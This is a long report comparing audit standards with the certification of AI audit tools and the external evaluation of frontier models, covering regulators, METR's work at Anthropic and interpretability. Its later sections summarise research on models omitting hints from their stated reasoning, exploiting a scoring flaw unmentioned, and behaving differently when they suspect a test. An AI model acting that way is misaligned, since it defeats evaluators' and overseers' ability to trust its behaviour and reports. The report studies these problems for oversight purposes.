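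Certification is the firm's process for approving a tool for a particular use. It normally covers the tool's inputs, its design and internal logic, and its outputs. If a tool uses a language model from an outside supplier, the firm usually can't examine the model's training data and may not be able to examine its logic either. The FRC says this "does not inherently preclude" using the model, but may affect how much testing the firm does.

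In 2018, the PCAOB listed other evidence an auditor could obtain about a specialist's proprietary model without examining the model's workings. The FRC likewise expects firms to rely more on output tests when they can't evaluate a tool's inputs and logic. It suggests testing normal cases, extreme cases, known weaknesses, and a wide variety of other cases, because it is hard to predict where an opaque tool will perform badly. Even with an assurance report from the supplier, a firm may need to test the tool in its own setting. It may also need to recertify the tool after an update that significantly changes its performance.

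The FRC sets no pass mark for AI tools. A firm may accept a greater risk of errors from a tool if the new procedure would still reduce audit risk more than the alternatives. This is reasonable in principle, because a tool that examines every contract and makes some mistakes may find more misstatements than a person who examines a few perfectly. But the argument depends on knowing how often the tool fails, and the supplier's secrecy makes it more important to measure this carefully.

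The board-minutes tool avoids most of the difficulty because the auditor still reads the minutes. The summary points the auditor to certain passages and may reveal a pattern they would have missed, such as a supplier dispute mentioned briefly at six meetings. If the summary leaves out a lawsuit, the auditor should still find it in the minutes, so the firm can tolerate more errors from the tool. The firm is considering building a more complex tool that might make a full reading unnecessary, but it is not confident that current models would be consistent enough.

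The contract tool has to be more reliable, because nobody checks its classification of each contract. The auditor tests the contracts the tool selects and only has to watch for signs that the others are riskier than expected. The FRC therefore treats the tool's accuracy in certification tests as a good guide to its accuracy in use. Test accuracy is a good guide only if the test contracts resemble the real ones.

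Checking a few of the rejected contracts would not replace those tests. Suppose the tool reads 2,000 contracts and selects 100, but 90 of the 1,900 it rejects are high risk. An auditor who examined 60 of the rejected contracts at random would have about a 5% chance of finding none of the 90. A better test would be to run the tool on several hundred contracts that experts had already classified as high risk and count how many it selected.

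The tool can also refer a contract to the auditor when the model has low confidence in its classification. This should catch some ambiguous cases, but not contracts that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

The FRC also suggests that a tool could show its chain of thought, with references to the information it considered, to help auditors interpret an output correctly. The FRC does not list this among the measures for making sure the output is right, which is sensible because a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. The references are more useful as evidence because an auditor can look them up.

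Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, told ICAEW that the guidance gave far too little space to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer because a machine produced it. Clark also wanted advice on what to ask vendors, since most AI tools in audits are features added to existing products. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, pointed out that smaller firms don't have the teams of technology and methodology specialists that the guidance assumes.

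### American and international rules

The PCAOB's 2024 amendments cover auditors who use software to analyse electronic records. They apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, starting with the 2026 audit for most US public companies. Suppose an auditor matches 200,000 sales to orders, deliveries and payments, and 400 do not match. Under the amendments, the auditor must determine whether those 400 items, individually or together, indicate a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls. An auditor who uses one analysis for two purposes, such as identifying risks and testing the sales figure, must do enough work to achieve both. The amendments set no minimum level of explanation for the software.

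The AICPA covers AI more directly in a practice aid for auditors. According to *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026), the partner in charge of an audit should understand the AI tools the team uses, confirm that the firm has approved them, and make sure staff use them properly.

AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard-setter, summarises the IAASB's draft revision of ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information they intend to use, whereas the current standard requires them only to consider these qualities. The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would decide which attributes matter for each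 procedure. Completeness would matter for the journal tool, because no model can find a fraudulent entry that is missing from its data.

A new appendix to ISA 500 would explain how these requirements apply when auditors use "technological tools". The IAASB is also revising ISA 330, the related standard on how auditors respond to risk. It has asked for comments on guidance about whether new technologies affect how consistently an automated control operates. That question matters for language models because they may treat similar cases differently.

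The new standards would take effect at least 18 months after their planned approval at the end of 2027, so for a company with a calendar year-end they would apply to its 2030 accounts at the earliest. In the meantime, the IAASB is publishing non-binding guidance for firms. The first of four guides on managing the quality of AI tools came out on 11 November 2026, according to ISCA's *International News*.

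### How people treat evidence from AI

All these rules depend on auditors giving an AI tool's output the right amount of weight. Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla tested whether they do in *Man Versus Machine* (2022). They gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's figure for a complex estimate. They told some auditors that the evidence came from a human specialist at their firm, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. They also varied whether management had used relatively objective or subjective inputs.

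The auditors proposed smaller adjustments to management's figure when contradictory evidence came from AI than when otherwise identical evidence came from a specialist, particularly when management's inputs were relatively objective. This bias would favour management. For example, if a company's allowance is $10 million too low, an auditor who trusts a specialist might ask for an increase of $8 million, while one who doubts an AI system might accept $5 million.

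Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In a later study, they found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An audit firm could encourage its staff to accept a tool by letting them adjust its output, but adjustments can make a good forecast worse.

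Other experiments have found the opposite problem. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
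|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced participants did better, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. This is a concern for audits, where junior staff do much of the detailed checking.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) studied a task closer to auditing. Consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company, and the spreadsheet was misleading unless they read the notes carefully. About 84% of those working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4. Current models are far more capable and might well solve that task. But a better model may make people less watchful, because they see fewer mistakes.

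Explanations do not necessarily help auditors judge an AI model's output. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An auditor who reads a convincing reason for a wrong answer may be worse off than one who has only the answer and has to check it.

The later experiments did not involve auditors, who are trained in professional scepticism and may lose their licences for careless work. The auditors in Commerford and colleagues' study trusted AI too little, but accepting its evidence would have meant challenging a client. Auditors may be much readier to accept an AI summary with no adverse findings, because doing so requires no such challenge.

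When auditors check an AI tool's output, the order of the work may matter as much as the amount. The FRC suggests that a reviewer might form an independent view to compare with the tool's output, such as a separate list of risks. This is likely to work better if the reviewer writes the list before seeing the tool's. Similarly, an auditor who reads a tool's summary of board minutes before the minutes themselves may skim the passages the summary doesn't mention, and so miss what it left out.

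A firm could measure how often its reviewers notice omissions by deliberately leaving information out of some summaries. If the tool leaves out something important in 4% of summaries and reviewers notice 65% of those omissions, 1.4% of summaries will still mislead the audit team. Across 1,000 audits with one summary each, 14 teams would be working from incomplete information about the company.

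## External audits of frontier AI models

Many of the AI tools that audit firms use run on a language model from an outside supplier, and the firm can examine little beyond the model's inputs and outputs. The suppliers are a few developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Until recently, these developers mostly judged the safety of their own models. In autumn 2026, six large companies promised the White House they would bring in external auditors. One of them, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also arranged for outside evaluators to work inside the company.

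External evaluators assess whether a frontier AI model is dangerous and whether its developer has it under control. Like the auditor of an opaque valuation model, they have to reach a conclusion about something they can't fully explain, but they have far fewer rules to follow.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control the accord calls for. Each closely resembles a control that listed companies use for their accounts.

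| Layer in the accord | Counterpart in financial reporting |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), and stop it from getting into computer systems it shouldn't | Controls over transactions, such as software that blocks an invoice with no delivery record |
| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems | Internal audit |
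| An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | The external auditor's report on internal controls |
| An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people | The audit committee |

This structure separates the people who run a control from those who check it, and lets the checkers report to directors who don't manage the company. It works only if the directors understand these reports. Equitable Life also had non-executive directors, but they relied on the executives to explain the actuary's figures.

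However, an audit under the accord covers only part of what a financial audit does. A public company's auditor may test its controls but must also give an opinion on its accounts. Under the accord, the external auditor assesses the controls and doesn't have to conclude that any particular model is safe.

The September text contained no dates. The companies agreed some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, by which time the White House listed SpaceX, xAI's owner, as the signatory. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

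- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against, and the companies will write those standards themselves. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

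### What the accord leaves out

The accord has no equivalent of "sufficient appropriate evidence". Suppose a developer's monitoring program is meant to raise an alarm whenever a model tries to use a password it wasn't given. One auditor reads the developer's description of the program and interviews two engineers. Another plants 200 forbidden attempts in the records and finds that the program catches 188 of them. Both could report that the control works. The second has much better evidence but no agreed way to decide whether missing 6% of attempts is acceptable, whereas a financial auditor would compare the possible error with materiality.

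The accord also doesn't specify who may do the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that without rules on assessors' qualifications, independence and conflicts of interest, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might even judge controls it had helped to design. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but auditing has needed similar rules for the same reasons. Desai also describes a new service from the AICPA and the certification company AIUC that includes retesting AI agents every quarter, which would help when a vendor changes its model after the auditor has tested it.

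The third gap is penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the administration announced no way to enforce it. By contrast, the SEC penalised both KPMG and the partner in charge after the Miller Energy audit. The accord could still have indirect legal effects. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators.

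California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices. It also gives public bodies a role in verifying that evidence. According to Ziosi's Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), the state still needs to strengthen the network of people and organisations able to do such assessments.

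### What evaluators can now see

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, in 2023. These teams mostly tested the models from outside. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had more access in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information, including the models' raw stated reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without the company's permission), but could not have made them hard to shut down. The companies had to approve what METR disclosed.

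In October, Anthropic announced that it had gone beyond sharing documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions. The update also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

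Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove sensitive details. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the arrangement in September, he said the company could redact information that was proprietary, legally privileged or a security risk, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

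Critics doubt that people working this closely with a company can remain independent of it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before Anthropic's October announcement, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence test that accountants must pass, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

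In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports two academics' related objections to embedding evaluators in AI companies. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, calls this a recipe for "cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that evaluators will make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. But he also thinks evaluators need access to people above all, because even a million documents are useless to someone who doesn't know where to look.

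Financial auditors also struggle to stay independent of the companies they audit. Solomon Block, an auditor convicted over the Equity Funding fraud, had an office on the company's executive floor. US law now limits auditors' ties to their clients and requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years. No such rules apply to an evaluator at an AI developer.

### What METR found at Anthropic

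Two assessments METR published on 5 November 2026 show how much difference inside access can make in judging how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI models can do much of the work of building better models, their abilities could grow faster than anyone can test them.

Anthropic's earlier evidence on this had been thin. In February it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because the model couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to settle the matter. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its conclusion primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The staff may have been right, but a financial auditor would have needed evidence beyond their answers.

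In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of 2. Anthropic wrote that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

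The public statement was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to 2. An auditor would be uneasy about a similar statement in a company's accounts. If a company's loan agreement lets its debt reach twice its earnings, and an uncertain estimate puts the debt at 1.97 times, it is not enough to tell investors only that the debt is below the limit.

METR then made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. It compared the recent pace of improvement with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

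| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same measure under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

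METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The table resembles an auditor's independent estimate of a toll road's value, in that reasonable choices lead to very different answers. Many auditors don't publish their ranges, but METR did, so readers can see how imprecise the figure of 2 is.

METR also reviewed the August report's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

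### What readers could not check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk.

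Readers must rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because METR describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations. For instance, Mowshowitz (2026) lists METR's central conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and one is that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Another expert might interpret the same internal data differently, but can't see it.

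Readers of a company's accounts can't see the auditor's working papers either. They have some reason to trust the opinion because the auditor followed published standards, PCAOB inspectors can read the papers later, and a careless auditor can lose the right to practise. Nobody has the job of inspecting METR's evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat part of the work while keeping the evidence confidential.

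### What stated reasoning leaves out

METR mainly assessed the company. An evaluator can try to find out why a model did something by reading its stated reasoning, studying its internal computation, or testing how it behaves in different situations.

A model's stated reasoning is the easiest explanation to use, because anyone can read it, but its value depends on how often it mentions what affected the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave multiple-choice questions to two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, first without a hint and then with one. One hint said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access to a computer system. A model that switched to the hinted answer had probably used the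 hint, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. They also corrected for switches expected by chance.

Claude disclosed the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. Both disclosed it less often on harder questions. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to abbreviation.

An invented case shows how little comfort a clean transcript provides at that rate. Suppose a model uses information it shouldn't have in 200 of 1,000 tasks and discloses this in 50 of them. An evaluator who reads all 1,000 transcripts finds the 50. Among the other 950, the model still used the information in

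150 ÷ 950 = 16%.

Before reading any transcripts, the evaluator would have estimated a 20% chance that the model used the forbidden information on any given task. Finding that information mentioned in a transcript is strong evidence that the model used it, but finding no mention barely changes the estimate.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model on tasks where it could earn full marks by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model learned to do this more than 99% of the time. In five of the six kinds of task, its reasoning mentioned the exploit in fewer than 2% of cases.

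Later results were more encouraging for difficult tasks. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation to get it right. When METR ran a version of the test in August 2025 with hints that were hard to decode, the models almost always decoded them in their visible reasoning. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that people could monitor most leading models fairly well, though not perfectly, through their reasoning, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Stated reasoning may therefore be better evidence about an elaborate plan than about a simple bias.

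A newer result suggests that some of this evidence is disappearing. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects on the models' behaviour were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that this was no longer visible in newer ones.

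### How a model adds 36 and 59

Mechanistic interpretability offers a way to check a model's explanation of its own behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered short questions. They built a simplified replacement for the model from parts that often corresponded to recognisable concepts, traced how the parts influenced each other, and checked the results by intervening in the original model.

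When asked for 36 + 59, the model worked in two ways at once. One set of patterns estimated the total at around 92. Another determined that the total ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the method children learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15, you carry the 1, and the tens add up to 9. An auditor who checked each step would find nothing wrong, but the explanation didn't match the model's internal computation. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to do addition in whatever way gave the right answers during training.

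The difference would affect how an auditor tested the model. An auditor who believed the schoolbook account might look for mistakes in carrying, while one who knew the real method would worry about the rough estimate. If the estimate came out at 101 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 105, and the answer would be wrong by ten. The auditor could then look for errors of that size.

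But explanations like this were hard to get. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. A prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyse. If each took three hours, an auditor trying to explain 400 of a model's decisions would spend 1,200 hours and understand about 100 of them.

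In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind described their shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on practical safety problems where partial understanding would help. As of December 2026, an evaluator still can't obtain a complete mechanistic account (level 5 on this report's scale) of how a frontier model produced an ordinary answer.

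Even a complete explanation would cover only the situation the evaluator studied. An evaluator who learned why a model refuses a dangerous request in conversation couldn't assume that it would also refuse when working alone on a long programming task.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluators depend heavily on testing a model's behaviour because its stated reasoning is unreliable and mechanistic accounts of it are incomplete. The auditor of the phone warranties could also rely on testing the supplier's forecasting program, because it calculated a provision the same way whether or not anyone was checking. A frontier model, however, may behave differently in a test than in use.

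Volkswagen, for example, installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test was running, so accurate laboratory measurements were a poor guide to emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often look artificial.

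Some models have voiced the suspicion that someone was testing them. This makes the test results weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use. It doesn't show that the model is hiding anything, since the model may be considering the possibility of a test without believing it, and might behave just as well without the suspicion. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 scenarios and the model misbehaves in none of them. If nothing about the test affected its behaviour, the evaluator could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of similar situations. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the scenarios, only the other 40 provide direct evidence of how it behaves without that suspicion. With no failures in 40, the evaluator can rule out only rates above about 7% at the same confidence level.

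Even those 40 may be unrepresentative, because they could be unusually simple scenarios. The evaluator also has to identify them. The usual sign is a remark in the model's stated reasoning, but Transluce's results suggest that a model may respond to who is asking without mentioning it.

In a 2025 study by OpenAI and the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, Schoen and colleagues trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also became more likely to reason that someone was testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement might disappear outside a test.

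Anthropic's researchers reached a similar result by examining the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. When they suppressed patterns associated with recognising artificial situations, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is one of the more useful contributions interpretability has made to an audit so far. It didn't require a full explanation of any answer, only identifying one influence on the model's behaviour and measuring the effect of suppressing it.

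Chiodo's solution is to sample what models do when nothing indicates that they are being observed. An evaluator with access to a developer's records could examine a random selection of ordinary conversations and tasks. This would be closer to the auditor's comparison of a provision with customers' later repair bills. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't let anyone anticipate problems. They are also poor at finding rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, an evaluator who reads 10,000 of them has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

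## Whether the audit bar can carry over to AI reasoning

Evaluators still can't explain how a frontier model reaches an ordinary answer. Auditors have relied on actuaries for decades, though, even though nobody can explain how an actuary's brain settles on a discount rate of 5%. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this makes it unfair to demand more explanation from AI than from people. The answer depends largely on the use, because evidence that is good enough for a model that reads leases may be far too weak to support a claim that a model will never do something catastrophic.

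### The argument for equal treatment

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics hold AI to a standard no human expert meets. A loan officer who turns down an applicant can give a reason, such as the applicant's debts. The applicant's scruffy clothes may also have influenced the officer, perhaps without the officer noticing. The stated reason is still useful, because a reviewer can check how large the debts were and whether the lender's policy allowed a refusal on those grounds.

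Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour. An observer can explain a chess computer's move by the currents in its circuits, by its program, or by its apparent goals, such as protecting its queen. People nearly always explain their own decisions by their goals and beliefs. Zerilli and colleagues would accept the same type of explanation from AI, and know of no human decision-maker who has had to give anything like a program-level explanation. They criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 opposed using AI for decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully explain those decisions. They think such a rule could keep better systems out of fields where the human experts are no more transparent.

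Audit standards mostly treat human experts this way. An auditor asks the actuary to justify the 5% and compares it with market interest rates, but doesn't ask for a psychological account of how the actuary chose it.

Medicine also accepts treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have sometimes led to harmful treatment. Surgeons used to remove the whole breast and the muscle beneath it from women with breast cancer, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the disease returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

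Equal treatment is easiest to defend when someone can check an answer without knowing where it came from. Suppose a customer owes a wholesaler money on 300 invoices and pays £48,310.52, and an AI model matches the payment to seven of them. Anyone can add up the seven and see whether they equal the payment, however the model found them. But there are about 40 trillion ways to choose seven invoices from 300, so many other sets probably add up to the same amount. The auditor has to ask the customer which invoices it meant to pay.

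AI is easier to test than a person in one respect. An auditor can give a model the same loan application 1,000 times, changing only the applicant's postcode, whereas a loan officer would soon notice the repetition. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also says that auditors can easily question an AI system repeatedly. It adds that the results are certain to reflect how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong a claim now that some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

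### What people know about human experts

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that human reasoning is opaque but argues that its opacity is safer. Human minds work much alike, and people have had a very long time to learn how they go wrong. AI models learn from different data, have different goals and change quickly. Hill's main example is an AI that destroys humanity while carrying out an order to make paper clips, something no human manager would do.

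The same difference matters in ordinary audit work. An auditor knows that an actuary may be too optimistic about interest rates, especially if the employer would benefit, and can look for signs of that. A language model might instead misread every lease that gives the rent in a footnote. A reviewer might not think to look for this error, because a trained clerk would be unlikely to make it so consistently.

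Hill concedes that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, it changed slowly, and people had observed it for a long time. The objection is therefore largely about track records, and a model can build one at a single task. If a company has checked one version's work on 100,000 leases, it may know more about that model's mistakes than about a new clerk's. The company would have to repeat some of that checking for a new version.

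Human experts also have licences and can be sued. An AI model can't lose a licence or pay damages, though the company that uses it can, and an auditor who relies on it remains responsible for the audit opinion. Human experts aren't always liable either. In the *Mertens* case, the pension plan's actuary was not liable for damages under federal pension law. Even an enforceable claim for damages offers little protection against a disaster too large for anyone to compensate.

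Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for another reason. People design algorithms and can change them far more easily than they can change a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what an algorithm does. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's software relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software pushed the nose down. An explanation in terms of goals and beliefs would be that the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing and acted accordingly, but engineers need to know about the single sensor to prevent another crash.

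A tester could have found the fault by feeding the software a false sensor reading, but someone who knew the design would have been much more likely to try that. The example applies less well to neural networks, because nobody chooses a network's individual weights the way Boeing's engineers chose to use one sensor when they could have used two. Günther and Kasirzadeh ask for as much transparency as is feasible at a reasonable cost, which would allow an opaque model when there is no good alternative.

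### Using a model people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues that there is often a good alternative to explaining a black box model post hoc. She objects to post hoc explanations because a perfectly faithful one would be the same as the model, making the original unnecessary, and a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which answers are in the other 10%.

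Rudin's main case is COMPAS, a secret program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error on a form is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 73%.

Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises the proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. Zerilli and colleagues assume that deep neural networks usually outperform simpler models. Rudin denies this for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments. In Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most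 1%, and interpretable results helped the team correct the data.

Many credit models use data of this kind, so it is reasonable to ask a bank what it gains from a model nobody can interpret. Reading leases is different because no short list of rules can cover thousands of contracts with different wording, so a company could probably justify a language model under Rudin's test.

A readable model can also reveal a problem that accuracy tests miss. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In their data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The most accurate model was a neural network, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home might have denied asthma patients the care that kept them alive. The researchers noticed the danger because a simpler model,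 trained on the same patients, had produced a readable rule that asthma lowered the risk of death, which tests on past patients would have confirmed.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' working understanding of a model and make doctors and AI more accurate together. The FRC also accepts approximate explanations for audit tools, but Rudin's objection fully applies when people treat them as proof.

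### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a model fails on 1% of tasks. The chance that it passes 300 independent tests is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%.

An evaluator who runs 300 tests and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a one in twenty chance of passing them all. The number of tests needed to rule out a lower rate is about 3 divided by that rate. The table also shows what each rate would mean for a model that does 10 million tasks a day.

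| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 10 |

If one failure turned up, the evaluator would need about 4.7 million tests, with no other failures, to support the one-in-a-million claim.

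Running three million tests is feasible, since 1,000 copies of a model would finish in 50 hours at a minute per test. Judging the results is harder. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 people for a year. A second AI model could do the judging, but if it missed half the failures, the evaluator would need six million tests. The second model might also miss the failures the first model is good at hiding.

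The calculation assumes the tests are independent. An evaluator might write 30 scenarios and reword each one ten times. If the rewording makes no difference to the model, there are effectively only 30 tests, which rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%.

The tests must also resemble actual use. Suppose the model runs overnight with an administrator's password in 2% of its real work, and no test includes this situation. The model could fail every time it had the password and still pass all 300 tests.

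Employers don't run three million tests on a new actuary. They rely on what they know about other people, including other actuaries, so they can be fairly sure the new one won't do something no actuary has ever done. Hill argues that experience of people doesn't carry over to AI in this way. Experience of earlier models helps, but only to the extent that the new model resembles them.

### Failures with no tolerable size

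The phone company's auditor could accept a £6,000 difference because it was well below materiality, and an error in the other direction might have cancelled it out. But if an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, the million requests it handled properly don't make up for it.

Auditors also learn from outcomes. If an insurer finds that it reserved too little for last year's accidents, it can correct its method before much harm results. With an AI model, there might be no earlier example to learn from before a catastrophic act.

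Other industries accept some risk of disaster. Aviation regulators expect the probability of a system failure that would destroy an aircraft to be less than about one in a billion per flight hour. No manufacturer could demonstrate this with test flights, so engineers test the parts and calculate the chance that enough of them would fail together.

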